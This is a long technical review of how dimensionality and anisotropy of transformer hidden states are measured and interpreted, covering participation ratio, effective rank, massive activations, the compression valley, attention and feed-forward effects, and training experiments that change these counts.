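Both averages describe only part of the spectrum. Guda removed the readout direction, computed the PR and rounded it to a whole number, then recomputed the PR from only that many top principal components. Discarding the tail lowers the PR if the variances decay slowly. For example, if the i-th variance is 1/i and d = 4,096, the whole spectrum has a PR of 48, but its top 48 components have a PR of only 12.

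With all components included, story openings had an average PR of 22.4 at one layer, at about 70% depth. Constrained prompts had an average PR of about 4, but that average covers five depths, so the gap between the two values reflects differences in both text and depth. When depth is matched, the PR is 4.0 for constrained prompts and 13.6 for story openings. The 22.4 is probably too low because it comes from fewer than a hundred prompts. The sampling formula for the PR raises it to about 30.

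Removing the readout direction probably matters much less. On constrained prompts, Guda found an average angle of about 84° between that direction and the main directions of variance. At that angle, removing the readout direction eliminates only about 1% of the variance along a main direction, compared with about 9% at the final layer, where the angle is about 73°.

The design of the constrained prompts limits the PR more severely than their number suggests. They combine 14 questions with four two-way choices of wording. If each question and each wording choice shifts the hidden state by a fixed vector, then after centring, the questions span at most 13 directions and the wording choices add at most four, so the PR can't exceed 17. Real hidden states also respond to combinations of question and wording, which can add directions. But a PR of 4 is much less surprising when compared with a limit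 of 17 than with 4,096 coordinates.

It isn't clear whether the leading directions reflect the questions or the wording. Guda says in one passage that they track surface form, and reports elsewhere that they separate the questions best. If they track wording, the four wording choices alone could produce a PR near 4. Adding a fifth and sixth wording choice would test this.

The same limit weakens a conclusion about model size. Guda found no clear relation between the PR and the number of coordinates across the ten models, with correlations of +0.27 on constrained prompts and −0.29 on story openings. Guda explains this by arguing that the linear readout keeps the number of leading directions small, so extra width doesn't add effective dimensions. But if the prompts limit the PR, we would see the same pattern even in models that use their extra width on other text. A better test would compare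 models of different widths on varied text, using many more independent samples than the measured PR.

Guda also cites a 2023 study by Cheng and others, who found intrinsic dimensions of around 10 in three OPT models with 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates. This is further evidence that dimension doesn't grow with width. It doesn't help much in judging whether 4 is the right PR, because the study used a nearest-neighbour estimate, which measures something different from PR.

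Hidden states with a low PR can still vary along many directions. The constrained-prompt states had a PR of about 4 because a few directions held most of the variance. After Guda removed about 14 leading directions, the remaining variation had a PR between 33 and 65, depending on the model.

More varied text usually adds directions, but it can lower the PR. When we pool several kinds of text, the total covariance is the average covariance within each kind plus the covariance of their means. Suppose that prose and computer code each have a total variance of 1 and a PR of 100, with the same covariance. If their means differ enough to add a variance of 1 along a new direction, the pooled PR is

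$$\frac{(1+1)^2}{\frac{1}{100}+1^2}\approx 4$$

The pooled states vary along every direction that the separate sets did, plus the direction that separates prose from code. The PR falls because this added direction accounts for half of the variance. A PR measured on a narrow set of prompts therefore doesn't estimate the model's full dimension, and the PR for broader text can be lower.

### How the count changes with depth

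Lombardo and colleagues mainly wanted to know where the hidden state holds information about the next token. At each layer they trained a lens, a map that adjusts the hidden state so that the model's unembedding gives a prediction close to the final one. They then took the directions on which each lens acted most strongly and measured how similar these were from one layer to the next.

On average, the similarity rose over the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%. These are the study's three phases, so their boundaries come from the lenses, not from a count of dimensions. In deeper models, most of the added layers were in the middle phase, and the two outer phases lengthened only slowly.

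The effective rank of the hidden states, computed separately, followed the first two phases fairly well. It rose through the first phase, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it fell by about 80 dimensions in the second phase.

Their abstract says that the effective rank finally "concentrates", but the main results show this for the layers' updates, the vectors each layer adds to the stream. The rank of the updates peaked in the second phase in all eight models and fell in the third in seven of them. Meanwhile, the updates became up to ten times as long. The fall in the updates' rank doesn't by itself mean that the hidden states lost dimensions, because the stream still contains what earlier layers added. But long updates along a few directions can give those directions a larger share of the variance.

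Joshi and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rose, peaked and then fell across the layers. They recorded the last token's vector from each prompt at two places, the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream after that block. The pattern was clearest in the feed-forward outputs, and the residual stream changed more gradually.

They used TwoNN and two related estimators. One, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours than TwoNN does, which makes it less sensitive to noise. The other, a maximum-likelihood method, averages over several neighbours of each point.

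Larger models tended to reach their peak dimension at an earlier relative depth and to end with a lower dimension. The Llama and Pythia families also had different profiles across layers. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the dimension rise and fall more steeply.

According to Joshi and colleagues, earlier studies found related patterns. Valeriani and others found similar profiles in transformers trained on proteins and images. Cheng and others, in work published in 2025, identified a phase of high intrinsic dimension in language models and linked it to abstraction and to transfer between linguistic tasks.

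In all of these profiles, the number of dimensions rises in the early layers. For what the layers write, it peaks and then declines, in both Joshi and colleagues' feed-forward outputs and Lombardo and colleagues' updates. The profiles differ for the later hidden states, where intrinsic dimension falls but effective rank levels off.

Both results could be correct even if they used the same statistic, because they come from different kinds of text. The answer to a multiple-choice prompt is one of a few letters, so the prompt's last-token states may become more alike closer to the output. The hidden states at millions of positions in mixed text have to support predictions from across the vocabulary. Applying both statistics to both sets of tokens would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

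### Does a peak in dimension mark the answer?

In most of the 28 models, intrinsic dimension peaked at or slightly before the layer where the model's answer became readable. Joshi and colleagues found that layer by projecting the intermediate vectors back to the vocabulary. They suggest that the peak marks a change from gathering context to committing to an answer.

How early we can decode the model's eventual prediction depends on the method. Lombardo and colleagues compared their trained lenses with a direct projection, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state without adjusting it. In the first phase, the direct projection ranked the eventual prediction first at about 1% of positions, while the trained lens did so at 20% to 35%. The direct projection reached 3% to 10% in the second phase and 30% to 50% in the third. Information about the eventual token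 is therefore often present long before direct projection can recover it.

If the multiple-choice study used a direct projection, the peak may mark the point where the representation of the answer turns towards its readout direction, and the model could have computed the answer earlier. Repeating the measurement with trained lenses would help separate these explanations. Even then, a peak that coincides with an answer doesn't show that the change in dimension helps produce it. Neither study tested this by intervening on dimension.

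### One long vector can hide a hundred dimensions

Massive activations, which are extremely large coordinates at a few tokens, can affect these counts far more than the choice of text does. For example, if 1,000 token vectors have length 25 and a mean of zero, and vary equally along 123 directions, their PR is 123. Adding one vector of length 1,000 at right angles to all of them lowers the PR to about 2.6.

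The squared lengths of the ordinary vectors add up to 1,000 × 25² = 625,000, and the long vector has a squared length of 1,000,000. One vector out of 1,001 therefore holds 62% of the total. Using sums instead of averages, which doesn't affect the ratio, the new PR is

$$\frac{(625{,}000+1{,}000{,}000)^2}{\frac{625{,}000^2}{123}+1{,}000{,}000^2}\approx 2.6$$

Dividing every vector by its own length fixes this, because the long vector then counts no more than any other. Centring doesn't help, because the long vector moves the mean by only about one unit and so remains about 999 units from it. The centred PR is still 2.6.

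Other statistics react very differently to the same vectors:

| Statistic | Ordinary vectors | With the long vector | With the long vector, after equalising lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR | 123 | 2.6 | 123 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 123 | 12 | 123 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 123 | 105 | 124 |

The last row uses shares of the singular values instead of the variances, as some definitions of effective rank do. This reduces the long vector's share from 62% to 10%, so the count hardly falls. Two researchers could therefore report effective ranks of 12 and 105 for identical hidden states.

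Measuring only the last token of each prompt usually avoids the problem, because massive activations mostly occur at the first token and at certain delimiters. Pooling all positions doesn't avoid it, even with more text, because each new text adds another first token.

### The compression valley

Such long vectors seem to cause most of the compression valley, a sharp drop in the entropy of hidden states in the middle layers followed by a recovery near the end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who credit the finding to Skean and others, measured it in each prompt separately. They arranged a layer's hidden states in a matrix X, with one row per token, and computed its singular values σ_j. They then calculated the entropy used in effective rank, with shares proportional to σ_j². They didn't subtract the mean first, so the exponential of this entropy is an uncentred effective rank.

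The experiment used six models with 410 million to about 8 billion parameters and 7,500 school maths problems. The entropy dropped at the layer where the vector of the first token, which marks the beginning of the text, grew to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual length. Within each model, this happened at the same layer for every prompt, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in this vector's length and in the entropy had a correlation of −0.9.

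A short proof explains why the two must be related. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value equals the largest value that ‖X**v**‖² can take for any direction **v**. If we choose the direction of the first token's vector, that token contributes M and the others contribute the squares of their components along it. So

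$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

where α is the average squared cosine between the other vectors and the first, weighted by their squared lengths. The largest share of the spectrum is then at least (M + αR)/(M + R). In the example with the long vector, M is 1,000,000, R is 625,000 and α is zero, which gives the 62% again.

This bound implies that the valley should be deeper for short prompts. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's length is about 3,044 and an ordinary token's is about 19. At these lengths, the first token of a 200-token prompt would hold at least 99% of the total squared length, and the uncentred PR couldn't exceed 1.02. In a 4,096-token prompt, the first token's share would be 86% and the limit would be 1.34. The ordinary tokens are equally varied in both calculations.

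In Pythia 410M, the theoretical limits nearly match the measured values in the middle layers, so the first token accounts for almost all of the low entropy there. Near the final layers, the other tokens' vectors lengthen, the ratio of the first token's length to theirs falls from over 1,000 to below 10, and the entropy rises again. Gemma 7B reaches a similar imbalance in a different way, with vectors that start out long and then shorten for every token except the first.

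Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed at most about twice as long as the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks at the first token also disappeared.

This is good evidence that the long vector causes both effects in that model. The connection with sinks is less regular elsewhere. Changes in the first token's length correlated at only 0.58 with changes in the number of attention heads that focus on it, and in some models the sinks remained when the compression disappeared. The link between length and entropy follows from the definition of entropy, but the one with sinks depends on how the model uses the long vector.

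It is also hard to tell how much entropy the intervention preserved, because the plots show normalised entropy while the text gives values in bits. For a 200-token prompt, a value of 0.5 means an effective rank of 1.4 if it is in bits, but 14 if it is a fraction of the maximum entropy. A value of 0.02 means an effective rank close to 1 on either scale.

### What the valley leaves open

A low entropy for the whole prompt doesn't show that ordinary tokens have lost dimensions. The simplest check is to recompute the entropy without the first token, leaving the model unchanged. Unlike this check, the intervention in Llama 3 8B also changed the attention and therefore the other tokens' hidden states.

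Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that hidden states from layers at 25% to 75% of the model's depth worked best for tasks such as classification and retrieval, beating those from early and late layers by 10% to 20%. They argue that these tasks benefit from a lower-dimensional representation. But the entropy describes the tokens within one text, and mostly reflects the first token, while a classifier compares vectors from different texts. The middle layers may therefore be useful for classification even if the vectors that the classifier receives don't have fewer dimensions.

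*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) claims that a single layer creates massive activations, which then keep a stable direction and make representations less diverse. A stable direction at the first token means that this token varies little between texts. Testing whether ordinary tokens also become less diverse requires measuring them separately.

The long vector may also explain why Lombardo and colleagues found that dimension stays high in the middle layers, where others found that it falls. Massive activations occur in Qwen models, so an effective rank computed from raw variances, with the first tokens included, should drop sharply where they appear. Leaving those tokens out would prevent the drop, and using singular values instead of variances could make it small. The two studies also used different models and text, so the best way to find the cause is to compute both statistics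 from the same hidden states, with and without the first token.

### A measuring procedure

The following procedure makes two measurements comparable and shows what is responsible when they differ.

1. Fix the hook point, the exact place in the model where the software records the vectors. For hidden states in a pre-norm model, this is the raw residual stream after a named layer. State whether the sample includes every token position or only the last, and describe the text, including any template that the prompts share.

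2. Report the treatment of first tokens. List the positions whose vectors are more than, say, ten times the median length, since delimiters can have massive activations too. Compute every statistic with and without these positions. Leave them out of the calculation only, because deleting them from the input would change the other hidden states.

3. Centre the data by subtracting the mean vector of the tokens that remain. Report the mean's share of the average squared length as well, so that readers can see how far an uncentred PR would differ.

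4. State N, both as the number of tokens and as the number of independent documents or prompts. Then repeat the calculation with a random half of the documents. The sampling bias in 1/PR is roughly proportional to one divided by the number of documents, so the two results give an estimate without it:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}\approx\frac{2}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{all}}}-\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{half}}}$$

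For example, a PR of 80 from all the documents and 67 from half of them implies a true value of about 100. If the correction is large, small errors in either measurement have a large effect on the result, so it is better to collect more documents.

5. Compare raw with length-normalised vectors. Divide each original vector by its length, centre the results again, and recompute the PR. A large change means that differences in length were influencing the raw PR. Both values are legitimate, but the normalised one describes only how the directions vary.

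6. Give the whole spectrum, as a plot and as a file of variances, for each layer and each kind of text. Next to the PR, report how many components hold 50%, 90% and 99% of the variance. If effective rank is included, say whether it comes from variances or singular values. Report any estimate of intrinsic dimension separately, together with the number of neighbours it used.

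## Why do hidden states use so few dimensions, and does it matter?

Several things concentrate the variance of hidden states in a few dimensions, including the text, the matrices that write to the residual stream, and the optimiser. Published experiments don't show how much each contributes, and much of the older research is about a different property, the large mean vector that hidden states share. Testing whether the concentration matters is easier. Groups of small models with average participation ratios (PRs) between 14 and 54 predicted text about equally well, but one model whose PR fell to about 2 in its early layers did badly.

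### The narrow cone

Ethayarajh (2019) found that the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen activations of BERT and GPT-2 approached 1, and concluded that the vectors occupy a "narrow cone". Many later papers treated this average as the standard measure of anisotropy. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, object that it mainly measures how far the mean lies from the origin rather than how the variance is distributed.

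A short identity shows why they are right. Let **y**_i be the direction of vector i, that is, the vector divided by its length. Averaging the cosine over all pairs gives

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbf{y}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j=\left\lVert\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf{y}_i\right\rVert^2$$

The average cosine is therefore the squared length of the mean direction. For the vectors A to D, the mean direction is (0.67, 0, 0) and the average cosine is 0.44. Subtracting the mean vector lowers the average cosine to 0 but leaves the centred PR at 1.22. An average cosine near 1 implies a low uncentred PR for the directions, but the centred PR can still take almost any value.

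A single coordinate can also produce a high cosine. Suppose vectors have 767 independent standard Gaussian coordinates and one coordinate that always equals 50. The constant coordinate adds 2,500 to every dot product and the others add about zero on average, so the typical cosine is 2,500/3,267 = 0.77, compared with about 0 without that coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel raised this objection in 2021, after finding that a few "rogue" coordinates dominate the representations of several models. If such a coordinate also varies a lot, it can lower the centred PR to a few.

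### Rare tokens

The best-known explanation of the narrow cone, which Gao and others proposed in 2019, blames rare tokens. It follows from the gradient of the training loss. When the model predicts token i with probability p_i from the final vector **h**, and the correct token is a different one, gradient descent changes the token's readout direction by

$$\Delta\mathbf{u}_i=-\eta\,p_i\,\mathbf{h}$$

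where η is the learning rate. A token that never occurs in the training text receives only updates of this kind. If the final vectors have a large mean, the readout directions of all unused tokens move the opposite way, and so drift together. The same loss also pushes **h** towards the readout direction of the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all readout directions. This moves hidden states further away from the cluster of rare tokens, which strengthens the mean that caused the drift.

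In 2021, Biś and others found that subtracting the mean makes representations almost perfectly isotropic. If they judged isotropy by average cosine, this result follows nearly automatically from the identity. Either way, rare tokens explain why representations share a mean, but not why the variation around it has a low PR.

### Does self-attention make anisotropy inevitable?

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested the rare-token explanation on models that read characters or bytes and so have few rare inputs. They measured the average cosine between hidden states in CharacterBERT, two versions of CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5 on Wikipedia text. Every model had clearly anisotropic layers, and the models that also predict characters or bytes seemed the most anisotropic.

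They then tested speech and image models. In three families of speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), the average cosine was at least 0.2 at every layer. Among four image transformers, BEiT and DeiT had anisotropic layers, but ViT had a low average cosine throughout and MiT seemed to be isotropic. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested, which don't rely mainly on self-attention, were also isotropic.

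These results show that anisotropy doesn't require rare subwords, but not that it is inherent to self-attention, because ViT and MiT also use self-attention. Machina and Mercer disputed that claim in 2024. The evidence better fits the weaker statement in an earlier version of the work, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), that anisotropy "almost systematically" affects transformers.

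Godey and colleagues also argue that a shared mean can't explain all of the anisotropy. In several models, including HuBERT and one version of CANINE, they found no significant correlation across layers between the average cosine and the length of the mean hidden state. But this doesn't rule out a shared mean as the cause, because the length of the mean also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If every vector at one layer is twice as long as at another, the mean is twice as long but the cosines are the same. Once we divide each vector by its length, a high average cosine always comes from a shared mean direction, by the identity.

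To explain how self-attention creates the shared mean, they first gave an untrained BERT block random token embeddings, added the same vector to all of them, and lengthened that vector step by step. At every step, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. As the vector grew, attention also became sharper, meaning each position put more of its weight on a few others. They then examined a BERT model at successive points in training. Its mean query and mean key came to point in similar directions in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones, and attention again became sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention, and that this pulls the hidden states away from the origin.

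Part of this argument fails on closer inspection. Write a query as its mean plus a deviation, **q̄** + δ**q**, and a key as **k̄** + δ**k**. Their dot product is

$$\bar{\mathbf{q}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{k}}+\bar{\mathbf{q}}\cdot\delta\mathbf{k}+\delta\mathbf{q}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{k}}+\delta\mathbf{q}\cdot\delta\mathbf{k}$$

For a given query, the first and third terms are the same for every key. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the result of softmax, so the alignment between the mean query and the mean key can't sharpen attention. The second term can, because a long mean query raises the scores of the same keys at every position, which would produce something like attention sinks. Self-attention may therefore be one reason training creates a shared mean, but a shared mean again explains high cosines and not a low centred PR.

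Checking which change comes first would help distinguish causes from side effects. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* makes this kind of comparison possible by tracking the geometry of EuroBERT, Pythia and SmolLM2 across training checkpoints.

### What attention writes to the stream

The centred spectrum depends on what each block adds to the residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compared attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models. They collected 10 million vectors of each kind, subtracted the mean, and left out vectors whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the average length. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of d, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

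An effective rank of 90% is compatible with the low PRs in the residual stream because Wang and colleagues calculate effective rank from singular values, which gives much higher counts than the PR. For variances proportional to i^(−0.75) with d = 4,096, the effective rank from singular values is about 3,630, or 89% of d, while the PR is 316, or 8%. "Few dimensions" therefore means that a few directions hold a large share of the variance, not that the rest are unused.

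The 60% figure also doesn't mean that attention outputs lie in a strict subspace. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about three-quarters of the singular values of attention outputs exceed 1% of the largest one. For feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, all the singular values do.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the difference to the output matrix, the one that maps the combined results of the heads back to the stream. Let Z hold the combined head outputs, one row per token, and W the output matrix. The variance of the attention output along a direction **e** is then

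$$\mathrm{Var}(ZW\mathbf{e})=\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\hat{\mathbf{v}}),\qquad \mathbf{v}=W\mathbf{e}$$

where **v̂** is the direction of **v**. The second factor is the variance that the heads supply, and the first is how strongly the matrix amplifies or shrinks it. If the heads supply a variance of 1 along some direction and the matrix multiplies it by 0.1, the output variance is only 0.01. Wang and colleagues found that the matrix compresses the head outputs into fewer effective dimensions than they had before.

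One possible reason is that attention heads write to overlapping directions. In the standard design, the number of heads times the dimension of each equals d, so the heads can fill the whole space only if no two write to the same directions. Any overlap leaves some directions with little or no variance. This explains why overlap reduces the number of dimensions used, but not why training makes the heads overlap.

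Directions with little variance can still be important. Wang and colleagues measured the damage from setting the vectors in that Llama layer to zero, then how much of it they could repair by restoring only the leading components. Repairing 99% of the damage took 39% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 97% for the residual stream. The tail of the residual stream's spectrum therefore carries information that later layers use, so a low PR doesn't mean the tail can be discarded.

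The concentration in attention outputs also creates a problem for interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Many features are dead, which here means that they never activate over 10 million tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found more dead features where the effective rank was lower. They then restricted the features' starting directions to the leading components of the data and used an optimiser designed for sparse updates. In an autoencoder with a million features, these two changes together reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

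### Layers that partly cancel each other

Layers can cancel each other's contributions to the stream, so the dimensions they write to don't simply accumulate. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the total contributions of different layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. Those of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or in similar directions.

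Two contributions of equal length with a cosine of −0.2 add up to a vector whose squared length is 1.6 times that of either one, instead of the 2 times it would be if they were orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer fully cancelled changes in one subspace and reinforced them in a smaller one. This would concentrate variance in the reinforced directions, though Patrawala and colleagues didn't measure the effect on the stream's PR.

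The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent at 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. GPT-2 and the Phi models don't have it. But small models with GPT-2's design have low PRs in their middle layers, so a low PR doesn't seem to require the pattern.

Patrawala and colleagues' check for chance also gives a rough estimate of how many dimensions a layer's contributions occupy. If two layers' contributions were independent and spread equally over all 4,096 dimensions, their cosine would have a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, and a value of −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero. When they repeated the comparison with contributions drawn independently from each layer's actual distribution, a typical cancellation was only about three standard deviations from zero.

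For independent vectors with mean zero and the same covariance, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√PR. The paper counts a cosine below −0.1 as a cancellation, and the most common value is near −0.2. If three standard deviations equal 0.1, the PR is about 900, and if they equal 0.2, it is about 225. Two layers with different covariances overlap less, so these values are better read as upper limits. Either way, the contributions behave like vectors in a few hundred dimensions, far fewer than 4,096.

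### Feed-forward blocks spread the variance again

Inside a feed-forward block, the PR usually rises. Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models from scratch and measured the PR of the block's wide inner layer before and after the nonlinearity. They describe the nonlinearity as reinjecting variance into directions that had little of it.

A two-neuron example shows how this works. Suppose the neurons receive t and −t, where t is spread evenly between −1 and 1. These inputs lie on a line, so their PR is 1. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns the pair into (t, 0) when t is positive and (0, −t) when t is negative. The line now has a corner, the variances along its principal axes are 1/6 and 1/24, and its PR is 25/17 = 1.47. The single number t still determines each point, so ReLU has spread the data over more directions without adding information.

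The size of the effect depends on the design. When Jha and Reagen removed LayerNorm from GPT-2, ReLU multiplied the PR by roughly 20 to 300 in the first two layers. GELU, a smoother function, left the variance in the early layers concentrated in a few directions, and the model predicted worse, with a perplexity of 3.22 compared with 2.99 for ReLU. Position encoding also affected the PR, which fell in the middle and deep feed-forward layers of a GPT-2 model without it. Rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position, kept the PR higher and lowered perplexity from 16.78 to 15.20.

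Comparing optimisers is particularly informative because the architecture and data stay the same. With AdamW, the usual choice, the PR before the nonlinearity collapsed in the early layers. The nonlinearity then raised it a lot, but not to the level reached with Muon, an optimiser that spreads each weight update more evenly over directions. Muon kept the PR high before the nonlinearity, so the nonlinearity raised it less. Muon also gave the lowest perplexity, followed by Dion, a related method, and then AdamW.

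This is good evidence that a low PR partly results from how developers train the model, at least inside feed-forward blocks. The inner layer receives its input through a learned matrix, so a collapse there could come from the hidden states or from the matrix. Measuring the PR of the residual stream in the same models would show which one is responsible.

Jha and Reagen also report that loss tends to be lower when PR is higher. In training runs at eight layer widths, the correlation between loss and the PR after the nonlinearity was between −0.85 and −0.95. Across the final models of different widths, it was at least as strong in most designs. But loss falls and PR rises during training, which produces a correlation whether or not one affects the other. Comparing widths has a similar problem, because a wider layer has both more parameters and more directions to use.

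Some of Jha and Reagen's own results go against the simple claim that a higher PR means better prediction. In models without LayerNorm, forcing the feed-forward weight vectors onto a sphere raised the PR above 600 and gave a perplexity of 3.12. Limiting how much each weight matrix could stretch its input gave a PR of only about 200 but a better perplexity of 3.00. Models trained with Dion likewise had high PRs in the early layers but predicted less well than those trained with Muon. They suggest that the PR of the middle layers is what counts.

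### Training models to use more or fewer dimensions

Changing the PR and then checking performance is a more direct test. Oskin did this with models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, d = 768, 125 million parameters), each trained on 8.9 billion tokens of web text. Nine ordinary models, identical except for the random seed, served as baselines. In the five usable ones, the PR in the residual stream dropped to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the final layer.

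The four failed models had very different profiles. In one, the PR fell below 5 in the early layers, and in another it rose above 130 in the middle layers. Oskin concludes that an intact PR profile is a sign of a usable model. However, Oskin screened the models partly by their final PR, so some of this association comes from that screening.

Oskin argues that the PR is low in the middle layers because the models keep next-token predictions out of the values that attention averages. If values from different positions already pointed towards particular next tokens, averaging them would blur the predictions. To test this, Oskin rotated the values slightly towards the readout in the trained baselines. A rotation of 10° increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated value instead of averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. This is strong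 evidence that the models keep predictions out of the values they average, but weaker evidence that doing so explains the low PR, since avoiding the direction of the answer at each position still leaves hundreds of directions free.

Oskin then trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer towards the readout. At each layer, the final normalisation and unembedding turned the hidden state into token scores, and the penalty grew with the angle between these and the model's final scores. Six of 15 seeds produced usable models. Their PRs over the first seven layers ranged from 9 to 21 and averaged 14, while the baselines averaged 24. Their results were close to the baselines' or within their range on perplexity, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and BLiMP (identifying which of two sentences is grammatical).

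| Training | Usable seeds | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity | Mean PR, first seven layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Every layer pressed towards the readout | 6 of 15 | 0.258 | 19.5 | 14 |
| First half pressed away from it, second half towards it | 2 of 8 | 0.161 and 0.237 | 33.0 and 20.6 | 4 and 22 |
| The same, with a dense rotation between the halves | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 | 54 |
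| The same, with a sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 | 30 |

The second row shows only that an average PR of 14 is compatible with normal scores, not that the pressure was harmless. The usable models satisfied it in a strange way, with feed-forward blocks adding about 9,100 to the score of the answer and attention subtracting about 8,100. In the baselines, the feed-forward total was about 255. Another version of the pressure, which pushed each layer to match the final probabilities instead of the angle, did damage the models. As Oskin increased it, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 0.271 to 0.142 and perplexity rose from 19 to 28.

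The last three rows use a different penalty, which keeps the first six layers at right angles to the readout and points the last six along it. Used alone, this penalty usually made training fail. One of the two models that finished training had a PR of about 2 in its first four layers and a perplexity of 33. The low PR may have caused the high perplexity, or unstable training may have caused both. During that training, the hidden states of the early layers grew to as much as 114 times their usual length.

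Inserting a fixed rotation between the two halves made training much more reliable. The dense version mixes all the coordinates at random, while the sparse version only swaps neighbouring coordinates and changes a sign, turning (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). The surrounding weights can easily compensate for the sparse version. A rotation doesn't change the PR of the vectors it acts on, so the higher PR in these models must come from how the weights adapted during training.

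Models with the dense rotation had roughly twice the baseline PR at similar quality, but they also had the two-phase penalty, which the baselines lacked. Comparing the two rotations avoids this problem because both had the penalty. The average PR was 54 with one and 30 with the other, although the ranges overlapped, and the three quality measures hardly differed. At this scale, a large change in PR had no visible effect on prediction.

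The directions also seem to be interchangeable. Oskin aligned two baselines by their readouts and found that their middle layers represented the same concepts in directions about as unrelated as random ones. In another experiment, Oskin prescribed a randomly chosen set of axes in advance, and the models used them, though perplexity rose by 0.4. Which directions hold most of the variance may therefore depend largely on the random seed.

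It is unclear how far this extends. All the models were the same small size and were trained on the same corpus, and LAMBADA tests only short passages and BLiMP only grammar. Oskin acknowledges that a model with a lower PR might do worse on tasks that depend on the directions it has lost. The averages also leave out the models that failed, and the experiments can't show how low the PR can go before quality suffers. One usable model had a PR of 9, while the collapsed run averaged about 4, but that run's training was also unstable.

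### When a lower PR helps

Rudman and Eickhoff found that a lower PR can be an advantage in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a specific task. They don't describe their measure, IsoScore*, as a PR, but it is one. It rescales the variances, measures how far they are from being equal, and then normalises the result in several steps. Substituting each step into the next leaves

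$$\text{IsoScore*}=\frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}$$

Their test case confirms this. For a 768-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 10, 6, 4, 4 and then 764 ones, the PR is 788²/932 = 666, and the formula gives 0.87, close to the 0.86 they report.

They added this measure to the training loss, with a coefficient that could raise or lower it. Small batches would make the measured PR too low, so they combined each batch's covariance with one from a much larger sample. Across three language models and nine tasks, lowering the PR tended to improve performance, while raising it made almost every result worse. An older method, which penalises high average cosine similarity, changed the mean of the hidden states but not their isotropy.

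These results seem to conflict with Jha and Reagen's, where a higher PR went with lower loss. But Jha and Reagen measured PR inside feed-forward blocks during training on general text, which requires distinguishing tens of thousands of possible next tokens. A fine-tuned classifier may need to separate only a few classes, which is easier when most of the variance lies along the directions that distinguish them.

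Rudman and Eickhoff also computed the measure from the pooled hidden states of all layers. Pooling layers, like pooling different kinds of text, can lower the PR when their mean vectors differ greatly. The penalty could therefore have moved the layers apart instead of reducing the dimension within them. Measuring each layer's PR before and after fine-tuning would show which happened.

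## Does the model use direction, length or both?

Changing the direction of a hidden state usually does more damage than changing its length, partly because each block in a pre-norm model reads a normalised copy, which has the same length however long the original is. Length still matters because the same output from a later block turns a longer state less. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by changing one property and keeping the other fixed, but these tests are easy to misread when the change in direction and the change in length differ in size.

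### What rescaling a hidden state does

Suppose we multiply a hidden state **x** by a positive number c just before a block reads it. The normalised copy stays the same, apart from the tiny effect of the constant ε, so the block's output F stays the same too. The new stream is

$$c\,\mathbf{x}+F(\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{x}))=c\left(\mathbf{x}+\frac{F(\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{x}))}{c}\right)$$

The next normalisation removes the factor c in front of the bracket. Multiplying the state by c therefore has the same effect as leaving it unchanged and dividing the block's output by c. The same is true of every later block, so lengthening a hidden state reduces the influence of what later blocks add at that position.

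When a block adds an output of length 6 at right angles to a state of length 20, the state turns by 17°. If we first halve the state's length, the same output turns it by 31°, and if we double it, by 8.5°. After the last block there are no more outputs to add, and the final normalisation removes any rescaling. A change in length can therefore affect a pre-norm model's prediction only by changing the state's direction later on.

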